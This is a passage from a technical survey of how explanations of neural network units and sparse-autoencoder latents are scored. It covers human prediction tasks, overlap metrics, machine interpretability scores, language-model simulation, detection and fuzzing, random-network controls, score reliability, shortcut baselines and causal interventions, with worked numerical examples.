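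The visualizations scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. A score of 0 means that a synthetic cat was about as similar to a real cat as a photograph of a pizza or an aeroplane was. Some mismatch in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a good visualization needn't have realistic edges and textures, but the mismatch continued into middle layers that researchers had described as responding to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues suggest this may be why photographs help people more than visualizations do. Natural exemplars pass the check automatically because they are photographs, but the check doesn't test whether they cover a unit's whole range.

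None of this explains why people score above chance on the two-choice task, which asks which image is closer to the maximum. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the proof allows such scores, because it only rules out a guarantee of them. A person's way of reading the images may happen to suit a particular unit, but there is always another possible unit, with the same images, for which it would fail. Nobody knows how to tell in advance which kind of unit they are looking at.

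This answer seems right, and it helps explain what the scores measure. People assume that a photograph resembling the references will produce a similar activation. The mathematics doesn't justify this assumption, but trained networks may often satisfy it. How often they do is an open problem, since it depends on what training usually produces. A good score is evidence that the assumption holds for the photographs in the test. If those photographs all come from the extremes, the assumption could still fail everywhere else.

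People may score higher on simpler units, though the evidence is tentative. Across 84 units in InceptionV1, people scored higher on units whose direction of steepest increase changed less during the first steps of making a visualization (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the amount of change and the score). But another measure of simplicity was not significantly related to the score.

### Recall, precision and a unit that responds to pets

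Testing the whole range requires a rule for combining many predictions into one score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, which the first section mentioned for its sanity checks, gives a common format for these rules. It covers 19 earlier studies with three ingredients:

- an activation vector, which lists the unit's activation on every input in a dataset
- a concept vector, which lists how far the explanation applies to each of those inputs, according to labels, human raters or another model
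- a metric, which compares the two lists and returns a number

Its main example is a unit that responds to pets. The dataset has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the first three, so its activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the one for "animal" is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

Recall is the share of active pictures that fit the explanation. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the explanation that are active. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that are active and fit the explanation, divided by the number that are active, fit the explanation, or both.

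| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| cat | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| pet | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| animal | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

Recall gives a perfect score to "animal", which is too broad, and precision gives a perfect score to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU scores "pet" above all three. A very common way to evaluate a written explanation is to show people the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and ask whether the explanation fits them. This measures only recall, so "animal" and even "picture" would score as well as "pet".

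### Two tests for a scoring rule

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* turns this example into two tests of the metrics themselves. Both start with a correct concept vector and damage it:

- The missing-labels test changes each 1 to a 0 with a probability of one half, which makes the explanation too narrow.
- The extra-labels test adds about as many new 1s as there were before, in random places, which makes it too broad.

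A good metric should give the damaged version a lower score. To pass, a metric's score had to drop by more than a thousandth of its range for over 90% of units on both tests. The units included real ones from vision and language models and idealized ones that match a concept perfectly.

Five of the 18 metrics passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 score, IoU and AUPRC. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and AUPRC summarizes precision over every cutoff for what counts as a match. Recall never dropped on the extra-labels test, and plain accuracy failed both tests.

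Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit is active on 10 photographs out of 10,000, and an explanation covers those 10 plus 10 others. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. But the explanation is still right about 9,990 photographs, so accuracy only falls from 100% to 99.9%.

AUC also fails. It is the probability that a randomly chosen active input fits the explanation better than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting as half. In the same example, it falls only from 1 to 0.9995. The two-choice task measures almost the same thing, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* classes the 2023 study of nine networks as using roughly AUC. A person who mistakes the dog-face unit for an animal unit loses marks only when the weakly activating image is also an animal, which may almost never happen in a test of extremes.

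The choice of inputs can also make a good metric less reliable. Correlation passes both tests when the inputs are a random sample of the dataset. But some studies of language models score explanations on a mix of half strongly activating inputs and half random ones. With that mix, correlation detected the extra labels for only 60% of real units, compared with more than 99% with the random sample. Oversampling the strongest activations makes correlation behave more like recall.

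A separate experiment checked whether each metric scored correct explanations above incorrect ones, using units whose correct explanation is known, such as those in an output layer. Correlation did best overall, which is some evidence that the tests pick out useful metrics, although passing them is meant as a minimum requirement.

An explanation can score well and still miss much of a unit's activation. In the imaginary dataset from the first section (20 dogs at an activation of 10, 400 cars at 0.5 and everything else at 0), the explanation "dog faces" misses half of the total activation, yet its correlation with the activations is about 0.98. Correlation depends on squared differences, so one dog counts for about as much as all 400 cars together. IoU depends on the cutoff for calling the unit active. The same explanation scores a perfect 1 if the cutoff is 5, but 20/420, or about 0.05, if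 any activation above zero counts.

No formula can say which of these scores is right, because that depends on whether the weak responses to cars matter.

More recent work builds on these ideas but hasn't settled on one approach. *NeuronScope* (2026) scores explanations of language model units by correlation on held-out inputs. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses several scores, including purity, which is low when a feature also activates on things its description leaves out. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds theory missing from the common format, including limits on how much a score can change between the tested inputs and new ones.

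### Units as weighted sums of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng have evidence that weaker activations matter. They set each unit in ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how much this changed the network's performance on each of 50,000 photographs. The 100 photographs that activated a unit most accounted for only about 1.5% of its total effect on average. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. Strongly activating photographs have more effect than average ones, but there are so few of them that most of a unit's effect comes from the other photographs.

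They therefore propose describing a unit as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(snowmobile) + w₂ × P(ski) + w₃ × P(dog) + …

Each P is the probability that a concept is present in the photograph, and each w is the strength of the unit's response to that concept. The probabilities come from labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well text fits an image. A fitting procedure chooses up to ten concepts and their weights to match the unit's activations over their whole range, adding a concept only if it improves the predictions enough.

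An explanation like this can describe a unit as responding strongly to snow and weakly to dogs. Earlier methods could combine concepts with logic, as in "snow OR dog", but they had to treat the unit as either on or off, which discards the difference between a strong response and a weak one.

On new photographs, the weighted sums had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations of units in a late layer of ResNet-50, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method tested. The weighted sums used about five concepts per unit on average. When a later study limited them to one concept, they scored 0.24. So fitting the whole range of activations helps somewhat even with one concept, but most of the improvement comes from using more concepts.

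The explanations are meant to help people understand the unit, and five weighted concepts are harder to keep in mind than one. With enough terms, a formula could predict activations well but be too complicated for anyone to understand. Five is probably still manageable, but even these longer explanations are far from complete. Their correlation of 0.38 means they account for only about 14% of the variation in activations (0.38 squared).

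### Asking people about the whole range

These scores came from a model's judgement of which concepts are in each photograph. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead wanted human judgements that reflected all inputs, not only the most activating ones. Their paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, has since been published as *Beyond Top Activations* (2026).

Their raters see an explanation, such as "lizard", with 15 photographs and select the ones that contain a lizard. The researchers then estimate the correlation between these answers and the unit's activations over the whole dataset. Labelling every photograph would be far too expensive, but a small random sample might contain no lizards.

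They solve this with importance sampling. SigLIP uses little compute to predict roughly where the concept appears, and photographs that matter more to the correlation are more likely to be chosen. Each answer is then weighted to correct for this, so a photograph that was ten times as likely to be chosen counts a tenth as much, and the estimated correlation still represents the whole dataset.

Raters also make mistakes, about 13% of the time in a small trial. If 50 photographs out of 50,000 contain a lizard, raters with this error rate would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule to combine the raters' answers with a prior probability that the concept is present. If that prior is 1% and two raters both say yes, the probability rises to only about 31%.

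The main study compared five ways of generating explanations on 100 units from each of two networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Every explanation was a single description, which limited the weighted sums to one concept. They still had the highest correlations on both networks, 0.18 and 0.15, when the prior was the same for every photograph. The other methods scored between 0.07 and 0.16. The lead on ResNet-50 was small compared with the margin of error.

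These numbers are low partly because of the remaining rating errors, but probably mostly because one short description leaves out most of what a unit does. Two of the methods used large language models to write detailed descriptions but did no better overall than simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues think one reason is that these methods use only the most activating photographs and so produce descriptions that are too specific. A description such as "a brown spaniel's face in close-up" might fit the top nine images but miss most of the other dogs.

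They also report that the methods ranked in much the same order by SigLIP's scores as by people's answers, and take this as a sign that automated scoring is reliable. The two rankings were similar for the vision transformer. On ResNet-50, though, one of the language model methods ranked fourth of five by SigLIP's scores and second by people's answers. It ranked third when SigLIP also supplied the prior for interpreting people's answers. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they fit Campbell and Fiske's warning about measures that share a method.

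## Machine-scored prediction and what it measures

Testing people is slow and expensive. The 2023 study of nine vision networks cost about $12,000 and covered 767 units, while a typical image classifier has tens of thousands. Researchers have therefore replaced human participants with a model of image similarity for vision networks and a language model for networks that process text.

### Image similarity instead of a participant

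Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the two-choice task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). Their Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) uses the same reference and query images a person would see. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure how similar each query image is to each reference image. A model called DreamSim, which its developers trained to match people's judgements of similarity, gives a number for each pair.
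2. For each query image, take its average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtract its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Call the result D.
3. Convert the gap between the two query images into a probability of choosing correctly: p = σ(k × (D₊ − D₋)). Here D₊ belongs to the image that really does activate the unit strongly, D₋ belongs to the other one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
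4. Average p over 20 trials with different images.

Suppose the unit is the dog-face unit and the query images are a spaniel and a bridge. The spaniel has an average similarity of 0.6 to the dogs and 0.2 to the buildings, so its D is 0.4. The bridge's averages are 0.25 and 0.45, so its D is −0.2. The two D values differ by 0.6, so if k is 6, p is about 0.97. If both images had the same D, p would be 0.5, which is chance.

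The researchers fitted only the constant k to human answers, using just 5% of the units with human scores. The unit's activations determine which images go into the trial but are not used in the calculation after that.

Zimmermann and colleagues compared MIS with the human scores from the nine-network study. The correlation was 0.98 for network averages and 0.80 for individual units. In a simulation, noise in the human scores limited the correlation for individual units to about 0.82. Each unit's human score comes from at most 30 answers. If people would get a unit right 80% of the time in the long run, a score based on 30 answers would typically be off by about seven percentage points.

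The 0.98 for whole networks is weaker evidence for DreamSim than the result for individual units, because two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS, also agreed closely with people about whole networks. For individual units, they reached only 0.50 and 0.70. A mediocre substitute for human judges can therefore still rank networks well, and only the comparison between units shows that DreamSim is better.

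The researchers also used MIS to make predictions in advance. They picked untested units with very high or very low scores in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, then ran the usual task with 236 new participants. People did best on the units with the highest scores and worst on those with the lowest, with randomly chosen units in between. This rules out the possibility that the score merely fits one old dataset.

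### What agreement with people proves

MIS is clearly a good substitute for a participant in the two-choice task. But agreement between MIS and human scores can't show whether the task measures understanding, because both use the same references and query images from the same extremes of the unit's range. If the task makes a vague idea of the unit look precise, MIS will have the same flaw. Convergent evidence, in Campbell and Fiske's sense, requires different methods, and these two are nearly identical.

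Apart from noise, a calculation that only compares pictures accounts for nearly all the differences between units in the human scores. People could therefore get their scores by matching pictures, without any idea of what the unit responds to. They may still form such an idea, but we can't tell from their scores, because someone who thinks "dog faces" and someone who thinks "this one looks like those" will both choose the spaniel.

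Zimmermann and colleagues hope that developers will eventually train networks to have a high MIS, but they warn that this could produce networks that do well on the metric while their workings remain obscure. For example, training could make a unit's most activating photographs look more alike but leave its responses to ordinary photographs as confusing as before.

### Scores before, during and after training

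Because MIS needs no participants, the researchers could compute it for more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that doing this with people would have cost over a billion dollars. MIS also works for any direction across units, including SAE latents. Scoring this many networks allows a new kind of known-groups check, in which the groups are networks instead of people. If a high score means that people understand something a network has learned, a network that has learned nothing should score at chance.

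Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and computed the average machine interpretability score (MIS) after each one. The score was above chance before training began, when the weights were random. It jumped to about 0.93 after one epoch, then declined for the rest of training while the network's accuracy kept improving. Accuracy and average MIS were also negatively correlated across the 835 finished networks, at about −0.5.

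The untrained network's units mostly responded to colour. Suppose one of them responds to blue. The nine photographs that activate it most strongly are mostly sea and sky, so anyone can correctly predict that another blue photograph will activate it too. That person knows something about the unit, but the network can't yet classify anything, so there is no learned skill for this knowledge to explain.

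The researchers suggest that the later decline comes from the order in which a network learns. The network first learns to detect simple features that people easily recognize, such as the blue that often surrounds a fish, because this is the quickest way to improve, even though these features are only weakly related to the categories. Further training replaces these detectors with more complex ones that are harder for people to understand. The photographs the researchers examined for units whose scores had dropped a lot were consistent with this explanation.

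A sceptic could accept this history and still doubt that the units became harder to understand, because DreamSim measures visual resemblance. A unit that responds to things people sit on might have a sofa, a bicycle saddle and a park bench among its top photographs. Those look less alike than nine patches of blue, so the unit's MIS would be lower, even though a few words would describe it well. On this view, the decline shows that photographs explain units less well as the units become more abstract. Giving people written descriptions of the same units could help test this. Testing people on partly trained networks would also help, since the human scores used to validate MIS all came from fully trained ones.

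The correlation with accuracy is less of a problem for the score than the untrained network is, because nobody had a strong independent reason to think that more accurate classifiers should have more understandable units, and the opposite is just as plausible. Units in wider layers tended to have higher MIS, as expected if extra width reduces the need for superposition, although the relationship was weak for one common type of layer and could have other causes.

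### Language models as explainers and predictors

Text networks need a different substitute, because their explanations are usually written. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 both to write and to test explanations of units in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. GPT-2 XL reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each unit has an activation on every token.

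The procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 sees passages that activate the unit strongly, with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. Another copy of GPT-4 sees only the explanation and some new passages, and predicts the unit's activation on each token.
3. The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted activations p and the real activations a, over all tokens in all passages:

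simulation score = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here ā and p̄ are averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Doubling every prediction does not change the score. Correlation was among the few metrics to pass the sanity checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

Most units are inactive on most text, so a few random passages may not activate a given unit at all. Bills and colleagues therefore reported two versions of the score, one using only random passages and the other mixing five random passages with five that activate the unit most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that the mixture makes the score less noisy but biases it towards strong activations.

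In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's summary of the work, reports that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 units, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the low scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

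The researchers had one check that didn't depend on comparing activations, which was to replace the unit's real activations with the predicted ones and see how much the network's output changed. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes this as the gold standard.

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the unit held at its average)

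If the predictions are perfect, the output doesn't change and the score is 1. Bills and colleagues found that correlation, which takes less compute, was a reasonable proxy for this score. They also confirmed that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, which matters because two copies of GPT-4 could in principle communicate through wording that means nothing to a person. But a reasonable proxy still allows for many bad explanations, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the top-rated ones were far from faithful.

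### Detection and fuzzing

An SAE can have millions of latents, and simulating each one's activation on every token takes a lot of compute. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) asked yes-or-no questions instead of predicting exact activations. They reasoned that a latent is inactive on nearly all text, so knowing whether it is active accounts for most of the variation in its activation.

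In the detection task, a language model receives the explanation and a passage and predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some of the tokens are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the ones the explanation describes.

EleutherAI, the research group behind the two tasks, gives the example of a latent that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" is too broad, because it also covers "the bus stop". It may still score well on fuzzing, because it identifies the right token whenever the latent is active. Detection would reveal the mistake only if the test included passages like the one about the bus, and a random sample rarely does. Paulo and colleagues accept that the choice of inactive passages needs more work, and they recommend using several scores together because each misses different errors.

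They estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and about $3,600 for the cheaper of two ways to run simulation. They also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted particular passages. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

This is weaker support than MIS has. People gave opinions about the explanations but didn't have to predict anything, so the result doesn't show whether the explanations would help them predict. A score also depends on which model makes the predictions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got higher simulation scores on average than Llama did with the same explanations, so the score partly measures the predictor's skill.

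### Random networks with good scores

The text scores face the same known-groups problem as MIS. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the model's initial weights, and others had random numbers with the same average size and spread as the trained weights. For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents, had Llama 3.1 70B explain them, and measured fuzzing by AUC.

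In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. The two sets of scores differed more in the smallest models, which fits with Bricken and colleagues' 2023 finding that such scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

A control condition shows that not all activations get high scores. A language model first converts each token to a list of numbers, normally the same list every time the token appears. Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token new random numbers at every appearance. Scores fell almost to chance because the activations could no longer be predicted from the text.

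Fuzzing detects whether a latent's activity has a consistent relationship with the text, but not whether training created that relationship. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, since any given word or concept appears only occasionally, and that random layers may preserve or even amplify this structure. For example, a latent in a random network might respond reliably to the word "Tuesday". The explanation "the word *Tuesday*" would then be true and deserve its high score. Using a better language model as the scorer wouldn't change this.

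Fuzzing missed a difference between the latents. In the random networks, a latent's activity tended to be concentrated on one or a few distinct tokens. In the trained networks, it was spread over more tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. This spread is only a rough measure of abstractness. The control's latents also had a high spread, because they responded to nothing in particular, so the spread and the fuzzing score are informative only when read together.

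### Random directions inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how strongly each latent is active, and a decoder, which contains the latents' directions. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions: one with a fixed random decoder, one with a fixed random encoder, and one whose directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points during training.

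They scored 200 latents from each by a form of detection, using 50 passages that activated the latent and 50 that didn't. Ordinary SAEs averaged 0.90 and the restricted ones reached 0.87, where chance is 0.5. The restricted SAEs also scored close to the ordinary ones on finding single concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

These are the best results among the restricted versions, and they come mainly from the version whose directions could move. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. This limit allows more learning than it might seem to, because a direction can stay within it and still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any target. Two random directions in a layer of this size typically have a similarity of around 0.02. The encoder, which determines when a latent is active, was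 also free to learn. A good detection score is therefore not so surprising.

The version with a random encoder is a fairer test of whether random activity looks interpretable, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. That is still a lot for latents whose responses were largely fixed by chance, so a few convincing examples prove very little. But the detection score distinguished this version from an ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

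### Different scores for the same latent

A score that measures something about a latent should stay roughly the same when someone repeats the test. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) checked this for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They used about 250 latents from each of two language models and varied one thing at a time: the text dataset, the random sample of passages from it, the model that wrote the explanation, and the explanation's wording.

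They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

An ICC near 1 means that each latent scores about the same each time it is tested, while an ICC near 0 means that the differences between latents are no larger than the noise.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
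| Model writing the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

(Each cell gives the result for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.)

Simulation and detection scores hardly depended on wording but depended heavily on which passages were sampled. For both scores, the ten best latents on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random sets of ten would. Someone who picks the most "interpretable" latents from a single run for further study is therefore picking largely by luck.

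Average scores were much steadier, so these results don't overturn the finding about random networks, which rests on averages over 100 latents. But the averages differed little between types of SAE, and not in a consistent direction. Together, the choices about the test accounted for more of the variation than the type of SAE did. The ICC can also be low because the latents are all about equally easy to explain, which leaves few real differences to detect. In that case, the scores would be less faulty than they look, but no more useful for choosing between latents.

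van der Ben and colleagues say that they tested reliability and not validity. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is perfectly reliable, and a flaw that is present in every version of a test won't show up as variation between versions.

### Counting marks without reading the explanation

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports flaws of this kind. Chen looked at how researchers construct the test items and asked how well a simple rule could do if it ignored both the explanation and the text.

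The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 randomly chosen SAE latents, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models. A typical run has 20 passages that activate the latent and five that don't. In the activating passages, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. In each non-activating passage, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, including weakly active ones, rounded up. As a result, the non-activating passages have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

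Chen's rule counts the marks in a passage. It outputs "no" if the count equals the fixed number for inactive passages and "yes" otherwise. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on active and inactive passages, was 0.969. The language models given the explanations scored 0.838.

The rule had an advantage because Chen supplied the fixed number, which the software computes from the latent's real activations. Another rule didn't use that number. It answered "yes" whenever a passage had fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run, and it scored 0.905. Chen had found this rule after looking at the data, so he tested it again on 500 new latents, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. The comparison was inconclusive on 27 runs from another model, Gemma.

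The files in OpenAI's simulation data list the five most activating passages first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 for all the others gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 units, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the files, so it couldn't have used this shortcut. But the comparison shows that knowing which passages activate a unit, without knowing which words do, is more than enough to score 0.16.

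None of this means that the language models were counting marks. To find out, Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that active and inactive passages had the same pattern of marks, and tested Llama 3.1 70B on both versions:

| | Original items | Matched marks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that counts marks | 0.969 | 0.499 |
| Rule that checks whether the middle token is marked | 0.979 | 0.494 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with the explanation | 0.861 | 0.860 |

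The rules' scores fell to chance and Llama's didn't change, so Llama had apparently been using the explanation and the text. Simulation gave further evidence that explanations matter. On newly built passages without the position clue, a commercial model called Jev had an average correlation of 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 when Chen swapped in explanations of other latents.

The problem is how people interpret the original scores. A balanced accuracy of 0.84 seems like strong evidence for an explanation when compared with chance, which is 0.5, but much weaker evidence when compared with the 0.97 achieved by counting marks. Chen recommends that researchers match the marks, cut passages so that the strongest token can appear anywhere, and report the best score that any rule can get without the explanation. For simulation, he also recommends reporting how well the predictions do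 within passages separately from how well they distinguish between passages.

Chen didn't show that published rankings of latents or SAEs are wrong. In the one published comparison he could rescore, an SAE with 131,000 latents had beaten one with 16,000 by 0.03, and removing the clues from the marks changed that gap by only 0.004. In another test, Jev ranked 49 latents in a fairly similar order whether or not the passages contained the position clue (a rank correlation of 0.73). But that test could easily have missed a problem. When Chen added a position clue to the scores of half the latents, the test missed it in all 200 attempts.

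## Whether knowing what activates a unit shows what it does

Someone who can predict a unit's activation perfectly on every input knows exactly when the unit is active, but may not know how its activity affects the rest of the network. A unit encodes information if an observer could recover that information from its activations, but the network uses the information only if it affects the output. Activation-prediction tests measure how well someone understands what a unit encodes, and they leave open whether the network uses it.

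### Two networks with the same units

Take a network with two inputs, A and B, each of which is either 0 or 1. It has two units:

- unit 1 = max(0, A + B)
- unit 2 = max(0, A + B − 1)

Unit 1 counts how many inputs are on, and unit 2 is active only when both are. Now build two networks from these units that differ only in the weights leading to the output:

- AND network: output = 0 × unit 1 + 1 × unit 2
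- XOR network: output = 1 × unit 1 − 2 × unit 2

| A | B | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output of AND network | Output of XOR network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The AND network outputs 1 if both inputs are on, and the XOR network outputs 1 if exactly one is, so their outputs differ on three of the four input combinations. Someone who knows the descriptions of the two units can predict every activation in either network but can't tell which network they are looking at. Unit 2 raises the output of one network and lowers the output of the other. In both networks, Unit 1 encodes the number of inputs that are on, but the AND network doesn't use it.

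A test that included the output unit would distinguish the networks, but the person would then be forecasting behaviour. Even correct forecasts of the output don't always settle what the network uses. Suppose the AND network had a third unit that was an exact copy of unit 2. The output could depend on unit 2, on the copy, or on both at half weight, and every activation would be the same in all three cases. Someone would have to look at the weights or intervene to find out which.

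### Checking 300 high-scoring explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues examined both what units encode and what the network uses. They studied 300 explanations that GPT-4 wrote for units in GPT-2 XL, chosen at random from those with a simulation score of at least 0.8.

In the first test, they counted an explanation as fully correct only if the unit was active on all text that fitted it and on no other text. They looked for both kinds of mistake:

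- To find text that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the unit, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and write a sentence around each.
- To find text that activates the unit but doesn't fit, they searched a large corpus for activating text and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted.

The average precision was 0.64, so about a third of the text that fitted an explanation didn't activate the unit. The average recall was 0.50, so half of the activating text didn't fit the explanation. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random units scored 0, so GPT-4's explanations contained real information. But the F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation scores, so a higher simulation score within this group was no sign of a better explanation. A weak correlation is partly to be expected, since all 300 simulation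 scores were between 0.8 and 1.

Some of the mistakes show what the explanations had missed. GPT-4 described one unit as responding to days of the week, but the unit was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and inactive on some days that didn't follow "on". Another unit, supposedly for small or minor changes, was about as active on words like "major" and "enormous". Most often, the text that activated a unit but didn't fit its explanation was unrelated to it but coherent in its own right, as one would expect if features share units.

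Huang and colleagues also explain how an explanation can be this inaccurate and still get a high simulation score. Imagine a unit that is active only on "2000", and the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong, so its precision is 0.5. Of the ten passages behind the simulation score, the five most activating all contain "2000", so the mistake can only show up if one of the five random passages contains "2001":

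P(the test catches the mistake) = 1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

Here p is the share of passages in the corpus that contain "2001". If p is one in a thousand, the test will miss the mistake 99.5% of the time, and the explanation can get a perfect score. Their own test would catch the mistake almost every time, because they deliberately include text about 2001.

### Swapping activations between inputs

The second test was about use, and it relied on a technique called an interchange intervention. This has three steps:

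1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the unit's activation.
2. Run the network on another input, the base, but replace the unit's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check whether the output is now the one that the source would produce.

For example, GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2000 is" with "2001", and "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". Suppose a unit carries the year the model uses for this task. If researchers run the model on the sentence about 2023 but give the unit its activation from the sentence about 2000, the model should output "2001". If it still outputs "2024", the unit may encode the year, but it doesn't determine the answer.

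In the AND network, swapping unit 2 always produces the source's output, and swapping unit 1 never changes the output. In the XOR network, if the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), swapping only unit 2 gives an output of 1 − 2 = −1, which isn't the right answer for any input. Swapping both units always produces the source's output. A unit can therefore fail this test when swapped alone even though the network needs it.

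For this reason, Huang and colleagues swapped groups of units as well as single ones. They chose six concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together accounted for about 80,000 of GPT-4's explanations. For each concept they designed two tasks that GPT-2 XL could do reliably, such as naming a country's capital, and made 256 pairs of inputs per task. They then ranked the units in three ways and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to all of them:

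- by GPT-4's confidence that the concept explains the unit
- by how closely the unit's activations on the test inputs tracked the concept
- at random

On most tasks, GPT-4's ranking did about as well as the random one. It beat the random ranking for numbers, but was still far behind the ranking by activations. An engineer who wanted to change what GPT-2 XL does with locations would therefore find GPT-4's explanations about as helpful as choosing units at random. Swapping all of the units had a clear effect on every task. In the first layer, the 20% of units whose activations best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of that effect, but this is still hundreds of units. No single unit could change the model's answer on any task.

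This is strong evidence against using these particular explanations to find what the network uses. It is weaker evidence against activation prediction in general, because the best of the three rankings was itself based on activations. The explanations may have failed mainly because they described the activations badly, as the first test had already found. A fairer comparison would use explanations that predict activations very well and then ask whether the units they pick out have the expected effects. The ranking by activations comes close to this, and it did find units that mattered, at least in groups. (It also had an advantage, since it used the same inputs as the test.)

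These numbers are as dated as the simulation scores, but the "2001" argument doesn't depend on which model writes the explanations.

### Whether easily described units matter more

Activation prediction would be a better guide to a network if the units that are easy to describe were also the ones that matter most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in image classifiers. They measured how strongly each unit favours one category:

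selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the category that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 10 on pugs and 0.5 on everything else has a selectivity of 9.5/10.5, or about 0.90. A unit that responds equally to every category has a selectivity of 0.

They then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. This correlation came almost entirely from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on a thousand categories, selective units again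 mattered no more than others.

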